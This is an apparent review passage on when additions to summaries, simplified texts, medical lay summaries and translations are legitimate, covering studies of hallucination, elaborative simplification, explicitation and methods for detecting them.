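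Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary. They point out that people summarise in their own words and draw on what they know. A sports report is better when the writer understands the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to take account of that audience. Cao and colleagues add that some background, such as the office Juncker held, is important for understanding the summary.

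Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, offered evidence that human writers often add information that isn't in the source. In XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, 59.9% of the locations in the summaries do not appear in the article. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because XSum's summaries are the articles' opening sentences, which introduce the text below them rather than summarize it. But Dong and colleagues also found that 95,387 training summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, about a third of the training set, had at least one location that was missing from the article, so the practice isn't limited to the BBC.

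The other side holds that a summary should report only what is in its document. Most of the earlier work that Dong and colleagues reviewed treated all extrinsic content as undesirable. The usual reason, as Ji and colleagues noted, is that nobody can check an addition against the source. The strict definition is still in use. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of labelled summaries, counts "water is odorless" as a hallucination if the source states that water has a smell. In *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, the instructions for finding hallucinations require the note to support every statement explicitly and unambiguously, so the definition of warfarin would count as a hallucination.

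Dong and colleagues partly solved the problem of checking additions by following links in Wikidata, a public database of facts, from the entities in each article. For example, one article reports a fire at Plasgran in Wimblington, and the journalist's introduction mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. Wikidata connects Plasgran with plastic recycling and Wimblington with Cambridgeshire, so a reader could check both additions. But a single link led to only 31.6% of the missing locations in XSum, and following two or three links hardly helped. Wikidata is incomplete, and it changes over time, while an article may name a president who has since left office.

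Removing additions can also introduce errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces an entity missing from the source with one of the same type from the source, then uses a second model to choose between candidates. The article about Zac Goldsmith mentions 2010, the year he entered Parliament. The method could therefore change the correct "2016 London mayoral election" to a 2010 election that never took place, unless the second model prevented it.

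Dong and colleagues tried correcting entities using stored facts instead. Among entities in XSum summaries that the article didn't contain, this raised the share matching the journalist's from 68.7% to 73.4%. Cao and colleagues used their detector to penalise false entities while training BART. By the detector's own estimate, factual entities rose from 82.8% to 90.1% of the total and true additions from 21.4% to 24.0%. If the estimate is right, a model can make fewer false additions without losing the true ones. But the same detector was used to train the model and to measure the result, and it often classified false additions as true.

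An addition could pass a perfect fact-check and still mislead the reader. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a basketball report which states that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team, and "added" implies that he played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something false, even if it is literally true. By this standard, the fact that warfarin was once sold as a rat poison could be a hallucination if it convinced Mrs Lind's daughter that the doctors were poisoning her mother. This is a good argument against accepting additions merely because they are true, but it doesn't rule out all true additions, since the definition of warfarin would mislead nobody.

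A reader may also assume that everything in a summary comes from the document. If the daughter reads an added explanation of warfarin, she may think the doctor wrote it. The mistake matters little for a standard definition, but more for advice or a judgement about her mother's health. A writer can prevent it by marking the explanation as an addition, though this makes the summary somewhat longer.

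Much of the dispute therefore depends on what share of the additions are true and how much harm the false ones do. Rejecting every BertS2S summary that contained a hallucination would have removed about eight false summaries for each true one, which seems worthwhile. Removing every extrinsic entity from the BART summaries would have removed slightly more true details than false ones. For news, that isn't worthwhile if the true details help readers. For a medical letter it might still be, because one invented dose can do more harm than several missing definitions.

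### What is known about current models

All the models in those two studies are long out of date. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so a larger share of their additions is probably true, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes no comparable figure.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant large comparison. It compares human summaries of Chinese novels, scientific papers, news, conference talks and EU laws with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Four automatic tools split each summary into claims and searched the source and the web for evidence. The researchers then repeated the test without the web search.

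When the tools could check claims only against the source, the models' average scores on the five kinds of material ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 would mean that the tools found support for every claim. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the claims therefore lacked support, though some of these were contradictions and the tools may have misjudged others. The human summaries scored higher than the models on everything except the scientific papers, where they scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. The human summaries of those papers were news articles for a general audience, and their writers often added background that was not in the paper. When the tools could also search the web, the human score rose above those of all five models.

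Web evidence must therefore have raised the human score by at least five percentage points more than it raised the models' average score. This fits the researchers' view that people more often add context on purpose and models more often fabricate. But they don't report what share of each model's additions was true. GPT-5.4 also did the checking for all four tools, although it was one of the models being tested.

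The instructions also complicate the comparison. The prompt for scientific papers asked the models to define technical terms briefly, so some additions were part of the task. The other four prompts forbade outside information. The journalists and editors who wrote the human texts received none of these prompts.

Qi and colleagues built a test set of 1,336 summaries by inserting correct or incorrect descriptions of entities, such as calling Belfast a city in the United Kingdom or a city in America. They made supported summaries, true additions and false additions equally common, so the set can be used to test a detector but not to measure how often models add true information.

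Vectara's figures from early 2025 are still the closest available to the share of additions that are true. Annotators called 72% of DeepSeek-R1's hallucinated summaries benign, and 37% of DeepSeek-V3's. Both are much higher than the 11% for BertS2S, but Vectara's detector had selected the summaries, and the label "benign" also depended on whether a reader would accept the addition.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) measured whether people accepted unsupported content, not whether it was true. In 13,280 judgements of output from 79 models, people who didn't know which model had written the text accepted about a fifth of the unsupported content, with little variation between types of hallucination (18.7% to 22.8%). The rest wasn't necessarily false, because people can reject a true addition that the task didn't call for, as the daughter might in the rat poison example.

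## When does an added explanation help the reader of a simplified text?

Simplified texts are for readers who know less than the original author assumed, such as children, language learners or patients. Shorter words and sentences help these readers only up to a point. "Warfarin", for example, has no simpler synonym, so helping Mrs Lind's daughter understand the word requires adding an explanation that isn't in the doctor's note.

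In *Elaborative Simplification*, Srikanth and Li (2021) gave that name to making a text easier to read by inserting definitions, explanations or clarifications. Their examples come from Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten by professional editors for different school grades. One article describes scans of Egyptian mummies and says that some mummies still have arteries. In the simplified version, the editor added a sentence defining an artery as a tube that moves blood through the body, and another explaining that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy. The second sentence makes sense only in this article, whereas the definition would fit any article that mentions arteries.

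To find more cases, Srikanth and Li used software to compare 1,042 articles with their versions for the youngest readers. The software found no match in the original for 6,207 simplified sentences. Crowdworkers checked 4,178 of these and confirmed that 1,299 were elaborations, meaning that the original lacked their content. This was hard to judge consistently. In a pilot, two experts who had studied the data closely reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, but 13 student volunteers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.37.

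Annotators also rated how closely each elaboration depended on its article. Just under a third were general enough to use in other articles, like the definition of an artery. A program that looked up definitions would therefore supply only a minority of what editors add.

Some of the editors' additions seem unnecessary. A story about an artwork on the National Mall in Washington gained the sentence "Every year millions of tourists visit it", which may interest a child but isn't needed to understand the story. Srikanth and Li did not test the Newsela additions on readers, but they cite 1994 work by Yano and colleagues, which found that language learners benefit from relevant elaborations. They also set aside when to elaborate, because that depends on what the writer believes readers already know. An explanation after every sentence might suit a child new to the subject, but most adults would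 find it unnecessary.

### Additions as answers to questions

*Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023) describes the explanations editors add as answers to implicit questions. The idea comes from linguistics, where some theories treat every sentence as the answer to a *question under discussion*, a usually unspoken question that arises from the text before it. In one Newsela story, a woman called Anderson notices something strange about a call center near her house. A child might wonder what call centers do, and the editor's next sentence explains: "Workers at call centers help people over the phone."

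Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers read all 1,299 elaborations in context and write the question each one answered. An automatic classifier then sorted the questions. Of these, 34% asked what something was, as in the call-center story. Others asked for an example (16%), a consequence (14%), a cause (12%) or an explanation of how something was done (8%). The words editors chose to explain were rarer than the average word in the article.

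This idea separates the definition of warfarin from the rat-poison fact, which neither the faithfulness rule nor the factuality rule could do. A lay reader of "Doctors started Mrs Lind on warfarin" is likely to wonder what warfarin is, which the definition answers, but hardly anyone would wonder what it was first sold as.

The idea doesn't help us tell whether an added explanation is true. The daughter might well wonder why the doctors looked for a clot, and the invented leg pain answers that question. A model that is good at predicting what readers want to know could add inventions that are harder to notice, because they appear where the reader expects an explanation.

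Questions also made a language model better at elaborating. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, add an explanatory sentence to each of 50 passages, and two linguistics students ranked the results alongside the editor's sentence. GPT-3's sentence ranked first as an explanation 19% of the time when the prompt included a question written by a person, and 8% of the time when it had only the passage. The editor's sentence ranked first 27% of the time. One passage mentioned that the short-story writer Alice Munro wrote about her life after the social revolution of the 1960s. GPT-3, given only the passage, continued with a quotation from Munro about the state of the novel that doesn't appear in the passage. When the prompt included a question about the 1960s, it wrote that they were a time of great change.

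Predicting which question an added explanation should answer is difficult. Wu and colleagues trained two models to write questions without seeing the editor's addition. Human raters found 42% of each model's questions reasonable, but the editor's sentence answered only 12% to 18% of them. After the statement that football is a rough game, one model produced a sensible question about what happens to players who get hurt, but the editor had explained why the game is rough. Several explanations can be reasonable at the same point in a text, and which one is useful depends on the reader. Wu and colleagues suggest letting readers ask for explanations.

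They also concede that elaborations "are hallucinations", since elaborations contain information missing from the original. They leave distinguishing helpful elaborations from undesirable hallucinations to future work.

### Do people agree on which explanations help?

Alshatti, Schockaert and Alva-Manchego (2026), in *A Meta-evaluation of Automatic Metrics for Elaborative Simplification*, asked people to rate elaborations directly. Their dataset, ElabEval, contains 500 elaborations of 100 passages from the same news stories. The editors wrote 100, and two small language models, one from DeepSeek and one based on Mistral 7B, wrote the other 400. Each model responded to two prompts. One asked for a sentence that would add to the reader's understanding, and the other supplied the question that the editor's sentence answered. Alshatti and colleagues chose small models to get a mix of good and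 bad elaborations.

Three native English speakers rated every elaboration. Two were postgraduates with a background in linguistics, and the third was a non-academic member of staff. Each first decided whether the elaboration was *cohesive*, meaning that it was relevant to the passage, contained no errors, logical inconsistencies or misleading examples, and was more than a repetition. Annotators who accepted an elaboration then rated its *informativeness* from 1 (nobody would benefit) to 3 (most people would benefit).

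The guidelines illustrate the scale with a passage about countries that did not support President Obama's plan to fire missiles at Syria. The speed of missiles is uninformative because it doesn't help readers understand why countries opposed the plan. A sentence saying that countries were concerned about civilian casualties is somewhat informative. A sentence explaining that Syria's allies might join the conflict and cause a dangerous escalation gets the top rating.

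The table shows how many of each writer's 100 elaborations a majority of the annotators accepted as cohesive, and how informative those were.

| Writer and prompt | Cohesive | Uninformative | Somewhat informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela editors | 95 | 18 | 52 | 25 |
| DeepSeek model, with question | 53 | 18 | 28 | 7 |
| DeepSeek model, general prompt | 37 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Mistral-based model, with question | 31 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
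| Mistral-based model, general prompt | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Both models did better when the prompt included the question, which supports the approach of Wu and colleagues. The editors did much better than either model, but most of their additions still received the middle rating. Of their five rejected sentences, one correctly explained what a grand jury does. The other four were fragments, such as "But there was another question," that the original search had wrongly picked up as elaborations.

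The three annotators agreed moderately on cohesion (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), and all gave the same verdict on 356 of the 500 elaborations. They agreed less on informativeness (alpha of 0.24), choosing the same level for only 38 of the 226 elaborations that a majority accepted.

Alshatti and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the annotators already knew. The guidelines didn't say who the reader was, so each annotator had to imagine one. An annotator who pictured a ten-year-old would value the sentence about call centers, while one who pictured an adult might see no use for it. Alshatti and colleagues plan to name a target audience in future, which seems the obvious first step. Annotators may still disagree, though, about what a ten-year-old knows.

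Alshatti and colleagues examined the 190 elaborations that all three annotators rejected. Of these, 103 were repetitions that added nothing, 59 were logically inconsistent with the passage, 27 contained hallucinations and one contained a misleading example. The small number of hallucinations doesn't show that the models rarely invent things, because the models were chosen for their uneven quality and the annotators didn't rate truth separately.

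The guidelines mention truth only through the word "errors" in the definition of cohesion, and their worked examples of incohesive sentences are about relevance, logic and repetition. One passage says that big cats split into several species about 6 million years ago. A model added that this period was known as the Mesozoic Era. The Mesozoic ended about 66 million years ago, but the annotators accepted the sentence and gave it the highest rating for informativeness. To a reader who doesn't know the dates, it looks like helpful background. Annotators who label a simplified text edit by edit can at least record such an error separately from usefulness.

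### How well language models judged the same elaborations

Alshatti and colleagues then tested whether software could reproduce the human ratings. Traditional measures, which compare an elaboration with the editor's sentence, were almost useless, and on cohesion they did barely better than guessing. This is to be expected, since a good explanation can share few words with the editor's or explain something else.

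Next, they gave nine language models the annotators' full guidelines and told them to reason step by step. Half of the elaborations in the cohesion test were cohesive, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. For informativeness, the table gives Spearman's correlation between each model's scores and the combined human ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the elaborations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

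| Judge | Accuracy on cohesion | Correlation on informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 75% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 0.50 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 59% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 0.37 |

Large models were clearly better at judging cohesion. Size made little difference to how well they judged informativeness, and the margins of error (at least ±0.22) are too wide to rank the models. Alshatti and colleagues had also removed cases in which one annotator gave the lowest rating and another the highest, so the test left out the elaborations that people disagreed about most. Changing the prompt had little effect on most models, although Qwen judged cohesion better without step-by-step reasoning (82%).

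The accuracy figures depend on the annotators being right. All the GPT models rejected ten elaborations that the annotators had accepted and given top marks, including the sentence about the Mesozoic. Alshatti and colleagues conclude that the models did not fully understand cohesion. But the models gave the better answer on the Mesozoic sentence, because it contains an error and the guidelines require elaborations to be free from errors. At least some of the disagreement may therefore come from models rejecting false statements that the annotators missed.

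The judges made real mistakes too. Among the elaborations that all three annotators had rejected, GPT-5 accepted four repetitions, four logical inconsistencies and one hallucination. One of the repetitions, which GPT-4o also accepted, added only that genes are passed down to children, right after a passage ending with "Genes are passed down from parents."

### Explanations in medical summaries

A wrong date for the big cats in a children's news story does little harm, but a patient may act on a wrong explanation of a drug. Suppose the rewrite for Mrs Lind's daughter repeats the common mistake of calling warfarin "a drug that dissolves clots", when it only makes new clotting less likely. The daughter might conclude that the clot has gone and that her mother can stop taking the drug.

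*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how often such additions are wrong. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca (a small model from Stanford) each wrote plain-language summaries of 115 abstracts of randomized controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Two fifth-year medical students checked whether the 345 summaries described the patients, treatments and results accurately. They also highlighted all added information, labelled it factual or non-factual, and explained why.

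Joseph and colleagues treat added explanations as a normal part of simplifying a text. They contrast this with ordinary summarisation, where researchers often treat any extrinsic content as a fault. In one summary, GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury "that happens if your head jerks hard", and the students marked the explanation as factual. In another, Llama 2 replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". The students also counted this as a factual addition, though it is a paraphrase, since the two terms mean the same thing.

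Both students annotated 75 of the summaries. Their agreement on which sentences contained added information was 0.65, measured with a version of Fleiss' kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance. Their agreement on whether the 48 additions they had both highlighted were factual was higher, at 0.86, so they rarely disagreed about the truth of these additions.

At least one of the students found a non-factual addition in 7% of Alpaca's summaries, 31% of GPT-4's and 38% of Llama 2's. The article's text describes GPT-4's figure as a share of its additions, but the caption of the results table says it is a share of summaries. The caption is probably right, because all three percentages correspond to whole numbers of summaries out of 115.

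Alpaca made few false additions because it copied much of the abstract. Its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals by a standard formula, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 lowered the reading level by almost three school grades. A model can avoid errors in its explanations by not explaining anything, so a count of false additions should always come with a measure of how much the model simplified.

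Some of the errors were subtler than a wrong definition. One abstract described a study to determine whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama 2 wrote that raloxifene *can* help prevent diabetes from weakening bones, which presents the study's question as a finding and leaves out the rats.

Another abstract concluded that morphine injected into the knee might be better than a steroid for arthritis because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 added that if "granny or grandpa" had arthritis pain, a morphine injection could help them more. The annotator noted that this was "technically true" but marked it as non-factual because it was bad advice. That is a sensible reason to reject the sentence, but it means the "non-factual" label mixes two judgements, whether the addition is true and whether anyone should say it to a patient.

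*Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* separates ratings of accuracy from ratings of helpful additions. Two radiology fellows each rated 500 summaries on several statements, including that the summary contained no inaccurate or misleading information and that it offered "beneficial supplementary information" not found in the radiologist's conclusions. A summary can therefore score well for helpful additions and badly for accuracy. But the raters were specialists, so their ratings show what doctors expect patients to find helpful.

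Newer systems can be very accurate on average. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports on a competition in which biomedical experts had also rewritten the abstracts by hand. Judges who didn't know which texts came from a machine gave the best system higher average marks than the experts for both faithfulness and completeness. But even though the systems rewrote one sentence at a time, the organisers still found some large and convincing hallucinations, which could mislead patients despite the high average.

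### Why checking against the abstract fails

If a doctor's note mentions warfarin without defining it, a tool that checks only for support in the note can't distinguish a correct added definition from a false one, because it has no information about warfarin. It will reject both, or accept both if it is set to allow additions.

In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) measured how often human-written summaries add information. They took 200 reviews of medical evidence published by Cochrane, each with an abstract and a plain-language summary by the review's authors. Four annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences decided whether each of the 2,740 summary sentences contained information missing from the abstract. Two people annotated each summary, and a third settled disagreements.

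They classified 44% of the sentences as "elaborative explanations", and found no related sentence in the abstract for 66% of these. Of the 1,213 explanations, only 82 were definitions, while 533 gave background and 512 described methods or results. The last group probably came largely from the full review, which the authors had written but the annotators weren't using. Some of these sentences would therefore count as faithful if the source were the whole review.

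Cohen's kappa for whether a sentence added anything was only 0.43. The two annotators sometimes disagreed because one had overlooked a supporting sentence, and sometimes because they differed over how closely the abstract had to match. One abstract called a breathing disorder the most important cause of illness and death in preterm infants, while the summary specified babies born before 34 weeks. Only one annotator accepted this as a restatement. The third person sided with the stricter reading because the abstract never mentions 34 weeks.

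You and Guo also tested five existing automatic measures on 88 FactPICO summaries in which every addition was true. They deleted the sentences containing additions one by one and recalculated the scores. Scores on three of the measures rose by about 2% to 6% as they removed these sentences. Using those three measures to improve a model would reward it for leaving out good explanations.

Their own method, PlainQAFact, treats the two kinds of sentence differently:

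1. A small trained model decides whether a sentence restates the abstract or adds an explanation.
2. If it is an explanation, the program searches medical textbooks and a clinical reference work for relevant passages.
3. It picks out key terms from the sentence and writes questions to which those terms are the answers.
4. A second model answers the questions using the abstract and, for explanations, the retrieved passages as well.
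5. The program scores the sentence by how closely the new answers match the original terms, and averages the scores over the whole summary.

To test this, You and Guo assumed that the authors' sentences were true and had GPT-4o make a false copy of each, for example by changing "two methods of birth control" to "five". They then calculated how often the method would score a true summary above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. With the abstract alone, the method reached 94.8% for sentences that restate the abstract and 72.7% for explanations. Adding both medical sources raised the result for explanations to 81.0%.

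Outside knowledge therefore helps, but only if the search finds the right passage. In one example, a contraceptive patch was described as a small, thin, adhesive square. The program generated a question about what kind of square it was, retrieved a passage about skin grafts, and answered that it was a gauze dressing. The first step is also unreliable, with an accuracy of 77%, which is understandable because human annotators often disagreed about the same distinction.

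When annotators had identified the explanations, GPT-4o scored 88.7% on them and PlainQAFact 83.3%, though GPT-4o's results varied more between runs. GPT-4o's training data presumably covered much of the medical background. In a further test, on summaries written by language models, PlainQAFact scored only 66.1%, below six of the seven alternatives. You and Guo attribute this partly to unreliable labels in that dataset. Another possible reason is that models make subtler errors than a changed number. For example, a summary can present the aim of the raloxifene study as a result and still have all the key terms correct.

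### What do readers understand?

All the ratings so far come from people judging an explanation on someone else's behalf. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested readers instead. Its participants were 50 people in the United States with no medical training, who each read summaries of six Cochrane reviews. For the first three reviews, they read the summary written by the review's authors or editors. For the other three, they first asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract. GPT-5.2 then wrote a new summary based on the abstract and their questions. This is close to what Wu and colleagues had suggested, since readers no longer depended on an editor to guess what they wanted to know.

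After each summary, participants answered multiple-choice questions that medical annotators had selected. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones. The difference of 0.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.4. Of the 50 participants, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

The explanations were only one of several things that changed, so their effect is unclear. Participants had discussed the abstract with a chatbot before they read the personalised summary, and that summary was shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398). Everyone also read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped, although Chan and colleagues found no clear sign of gradual learning. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers would have to give similar readers the same summary with and without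 them.

Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, with the largest difference in how well the summaries explained unfamiliar concepts. But these ratings had almost no correlation with how much the participants understood. Chan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which readers rated model-written and human-written summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. If readers can't tell whether an explanation has helped them, an annotator's guess that it would help most people is weak evidence that it does. ElabEval's informativeness scores would therefore be a poor guide to comprehension even if the annotators had agreed.

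Five participants scored more than one point lower with the personalised summaries. They had done unusually well on the first three reviews, so part of the drop may be due to chance. Chan and colleagues nevertheless read these participants' conversations with the chatbot and found three ways the added background might have misled them.

One participant was reading about programmes to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare centres. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, which made them sound useful. The review had found little or no effect, and the participant chose answers that contradicted the review. Another participant asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, then missed questions about whether the treatments worked and what harm they did. In the third case, the chatbot emphasised that doctors recommend certain cough medicines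 for children over two. Asked which age group raised safety concerns, the participant picked the older children instead of those under two.

The definitions in the second case may all have been correct and were what the reader had asked for, but they could still have done harm by taking attention away from the findings. If Mrs Lind's daughter received three paragraphs about how warfarin works, she might overlook the need for a blood test every two weeks.

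Chan and colleagues also had five models try to tailor their explanations to each participant without a conversation, using information such as the participant's education and familiarity with the topic. GPT-5.2 then checked the summaries. It checked claims that restated the abstract against the abstract itself, and checked added explanations against five passages from PubMed, a database of medical research. Each claim scored 1 if the evidence fully supported it, 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all.

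| Summaries by GPT-5.2 | Share of requested explanations included | Support for restated claims | Support for added explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reader information | 33% | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| With reader information | 55% | 0.95 | 0.51 |

When given information about the reader, GPT-5.2 included more of the definitions, background and examples that participants had asked for, but the retrieved passages supported a smaller share of its explanations. The other four models showed the same pattern. An unsupported explanation may still be true, because five passages may not cover a fact that any textbook contains. As the judge, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 91% of 77 sampled claims, so its verdicts were fairly reliable. The drop in support may mean that tailored explanations are more often wrong, or only that they are more specific and therefore less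 likely to appear in five passages.

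## When is a translator's addition legitimate?

A reader of a translation may lack background because they live in another country. French readers are likely to know who Dominique de Villepin is, but many English readers are not. A translator may therefore write "the former French Prime Minister Dominique de Villepin" where the French has only the name. Translators call this *explicitation*.

Han, Boyd-Graber and Carpuat (2023), in *Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation*, trace the term "explicitation" to the linguists Vinay and Darbelnet. They defined it in 1958 as introducing details that the source leaves implicit but that are clear from the context or situation. Later scholars separated explicitation that results from differences in grammar or style from *pragmatic* explicitation, which supplies background that the original readers share but the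 new readers lack.

"Implicit" has a wider meaning here than in the definition of entailment. A sentence that names de Villepin does not entail that he was prime minister. Explicitation therefore covers both details that the source supports and details that come from outside it.

### What professional rules allow

In the certification exam of the American Translators Association (2022), a candidate loses points for adding "superfluous elements of meaning", including a change of tone such as irony. Under the guidelines, candidates should resist inserting clarifying material but may use explicitation if the details are "available from contextual knowledge or the situation described in the source text". Under the association's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2023), an error carries between 1 and 16 penalty points, and a passage with 18 points fails.

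Suppose a translator, translating the note about Mrs Lind for a relative abroad, writes that she has a blood test every two weeks "to check how quickly her blood clots". The note doesn't give the purpose of the test, but this is the usual reason for testing someone on warfarin, so the addition seems to meet the condition. Adding invented leg pain would not. The definition of warfarin is a harder case, because a grader could call it either explicitation or the clarifying material that candidates should resist adding. The exam also assumes educated readers, who need fewer definitions than some patients' relatives.

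The American Translators Association's *Demystifying ATA's Certification Exam* gives an example of a translation that goes too far. A Spanish letter says the tax service has detected anomalies in someone's fiscal situation. Translating this as "irregularities in your tax position" is acceptable, but "evidence of fraud in your tax return" is not, since an anomaly may be an honest mistake.

Many translation companies and researchers use a catalogue of errors called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2018) defines an addition as text in the translation that is not present in the source. Its example is part of another translation that someone pasted in by accident. The definition alone would also cover "the former French Prime Minister". But MQM treats addition as a type of accuracy error, and the accuracy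 category allows any differences that the job's specifications authorise. A translator who adds explanations the client asked for has therefore made no error.

An earlier version, *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), also excuses most potential errors if the translator made the change intentionally and appropriately. An evaluator has no good way to establish a language model's intent, so only the test of appropriateness is much use for judging its output.

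A translator can also make an error by adding nothing. Lommel and colleagues include an error category for cultural references that the intended audience won't understand, such as references to popular Greek music in a marketing text translated into English.

### Four degrees of overgeneration

The 2013 version of MQM suggested that a basic check of machine translation could ignore additions, because machines seldom made them. Language models have changed this. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's hallucinations differed in kind from those of conventional translation systems, and were mostly translations into the wrong language, extra content and failed attempts to translate.

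*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) examines the extra content that language models produce in commercial translation. Vasileva and Sim, who work at the machine translation business Language Weaver, call all such content *overgeneration*, a word that also appears in the full name of SHROOM, a series of competitions in detecting hallucinations. They distinguish four degrees of it.

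| Degree | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Words or symbols repeated to an extreme | The Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times in a row |
| Detached | Fluent text with almost nothing from the source | An apology for declining to translate a segment |
| Partially detached | A translation with chunks of extra text | An opening such as "Translation into Italian:" |
| Minimally detached | A largely correct translation with a couple of extra words | "North Korea's" where the source has "its" |

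The degrees measure how much of the output lacks a basis in the source, which is a poor guide to harm. A user can quickly delete an unwanted opening line but may never notice the two extra words about North Korea.

In that example, the English source says that the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatens global peace. The Dutch translation names North Korea, although the English sentence by itself could equally be about Iran. Vasileva and Sim call the addition a hallucination and warn that it could be politically insensitive.

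They contrast it with expansions that translators checked and approved. One model turned "Biden's DOJ" into "il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden", spelling out "DOJ" for Italian readers who may not know the abbreviation. Another translation turned "Al's was around the corner" into "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo", adding the word for "shop".

These examples have different amounts of support. The passage about the DOJ gives the department's full name in its first sentence, so the expansion isn't strictly an addition. "Shop" is an inference, since out of context Al's could be a bar or Al's home. "North Korea's" is also an inference, and would be reasonable if the previous sentence had been about North Korea. *PETra* (Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a collection of explicitations by human translators, includes a very similar change, in which the translator added "Dalai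 Lama" to explain who "him" was. To judge such a change, a checker needs the surrounding text and sometimes facts from outside it.

### How the two detection methods work

Vasileva and Sim tested two ways of finding overgeneration. The first uses a *quality estimation* model, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it with a human one. They had trained theirs on about 850,000 sentence pairs, then trained it further on artificial examples of overgeneration so that it would score them lower.

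The second method, CheckAlign, looks for words in the translation that correspond to nothing in the source:

1. A program called AwesomeAlign links words in the translation with the source words they seem to translate.
2. CheckAlign goes through the translation in order and finds the words without a link.
3. If two or more unlinked words stand next to each other, it flags them as an overgeneration.

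CheckAlign flagged the three words "di Giustizia di" when "Biden's DOJ" was translated as "il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden". AwesomeAlign presumably linked "Dipartimento" with "DOJ" and "Biden" with "Biden's", which left those three words without a link.

In the Dutch sentence about missiles, "van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea") has no counterpart in the English, so under the same steps it should also form a run of unlinked words. The method can find both expansions, but it cannot determine which one is right because it uses no information about what DOJ stands for or whose missile program the text describes.

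CheckAlign can also flag a translation because of ordinary differences between languages. In an advertisement for a toy train, "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces" became "i bambini avranno a disposizione 56 pezzi", where "avranno a disposizione" translates "get". CheckAlign flagged this correct translation because AwesomeAlign had not linked all three Italian words to the English verb.

### Results on the test sets

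The table covers six of the seven test sets. *Precision* is the share of flagged segments that contained an overgeneration according to the labels. *Recall* is the share of labelled overgenerations that the method found.

| Test set | Segments | Labelled overgenerations | Quality model: precision / recall | CheckAlign: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output from a 2024 translation competition | 4,901 | 54 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
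| Output from older German–English systems | 380 | 380 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.61 |
| Cases noticed by the company's developers | 955 | 239 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Errors reported from automatic post-editing | 44 | 22 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Artificial opening lines | 695 | 695 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Minimally detached, English to Italian | 197 | 22 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |

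The seventh set, from a trial for a customer, had 71 overgenerations in 92 segments. The quality model found 87% of them, and the two methods together found all 71.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Two sets contain only labelled overgenerations, so false alarms were impossible and precision had to be 1.00. For the competition set, Vasileva and Sim looked for overgenerations among the worst translations and took clean examples from translations with a perfect score. Most of the overgenerations were refusals or comments about the translation, which differ greatly from a perfect translation.

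The last set is the most relevant to explicitation and the hardest. The quality model detected only 4 of the 22 overgenerations, probably because a translation with two extra words is still good overall. CheckAlign detected 17 but also wrongly flagged 59 of the other 175 segments. Counting a segment as flagged if either method flagged it gave the same result as CheckAlign alone.

Vasileva and Sim report that CheckAlign missed five overgenerations because each was a single word. Lowering the threshold to one word would have caught more of them but produced too many false alarms. In one missed case, the Italian text had a "breathtaking" sea view where the English had only a view, a difference a hotel guest might have reason to complain about.

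### How common are helpful additions?

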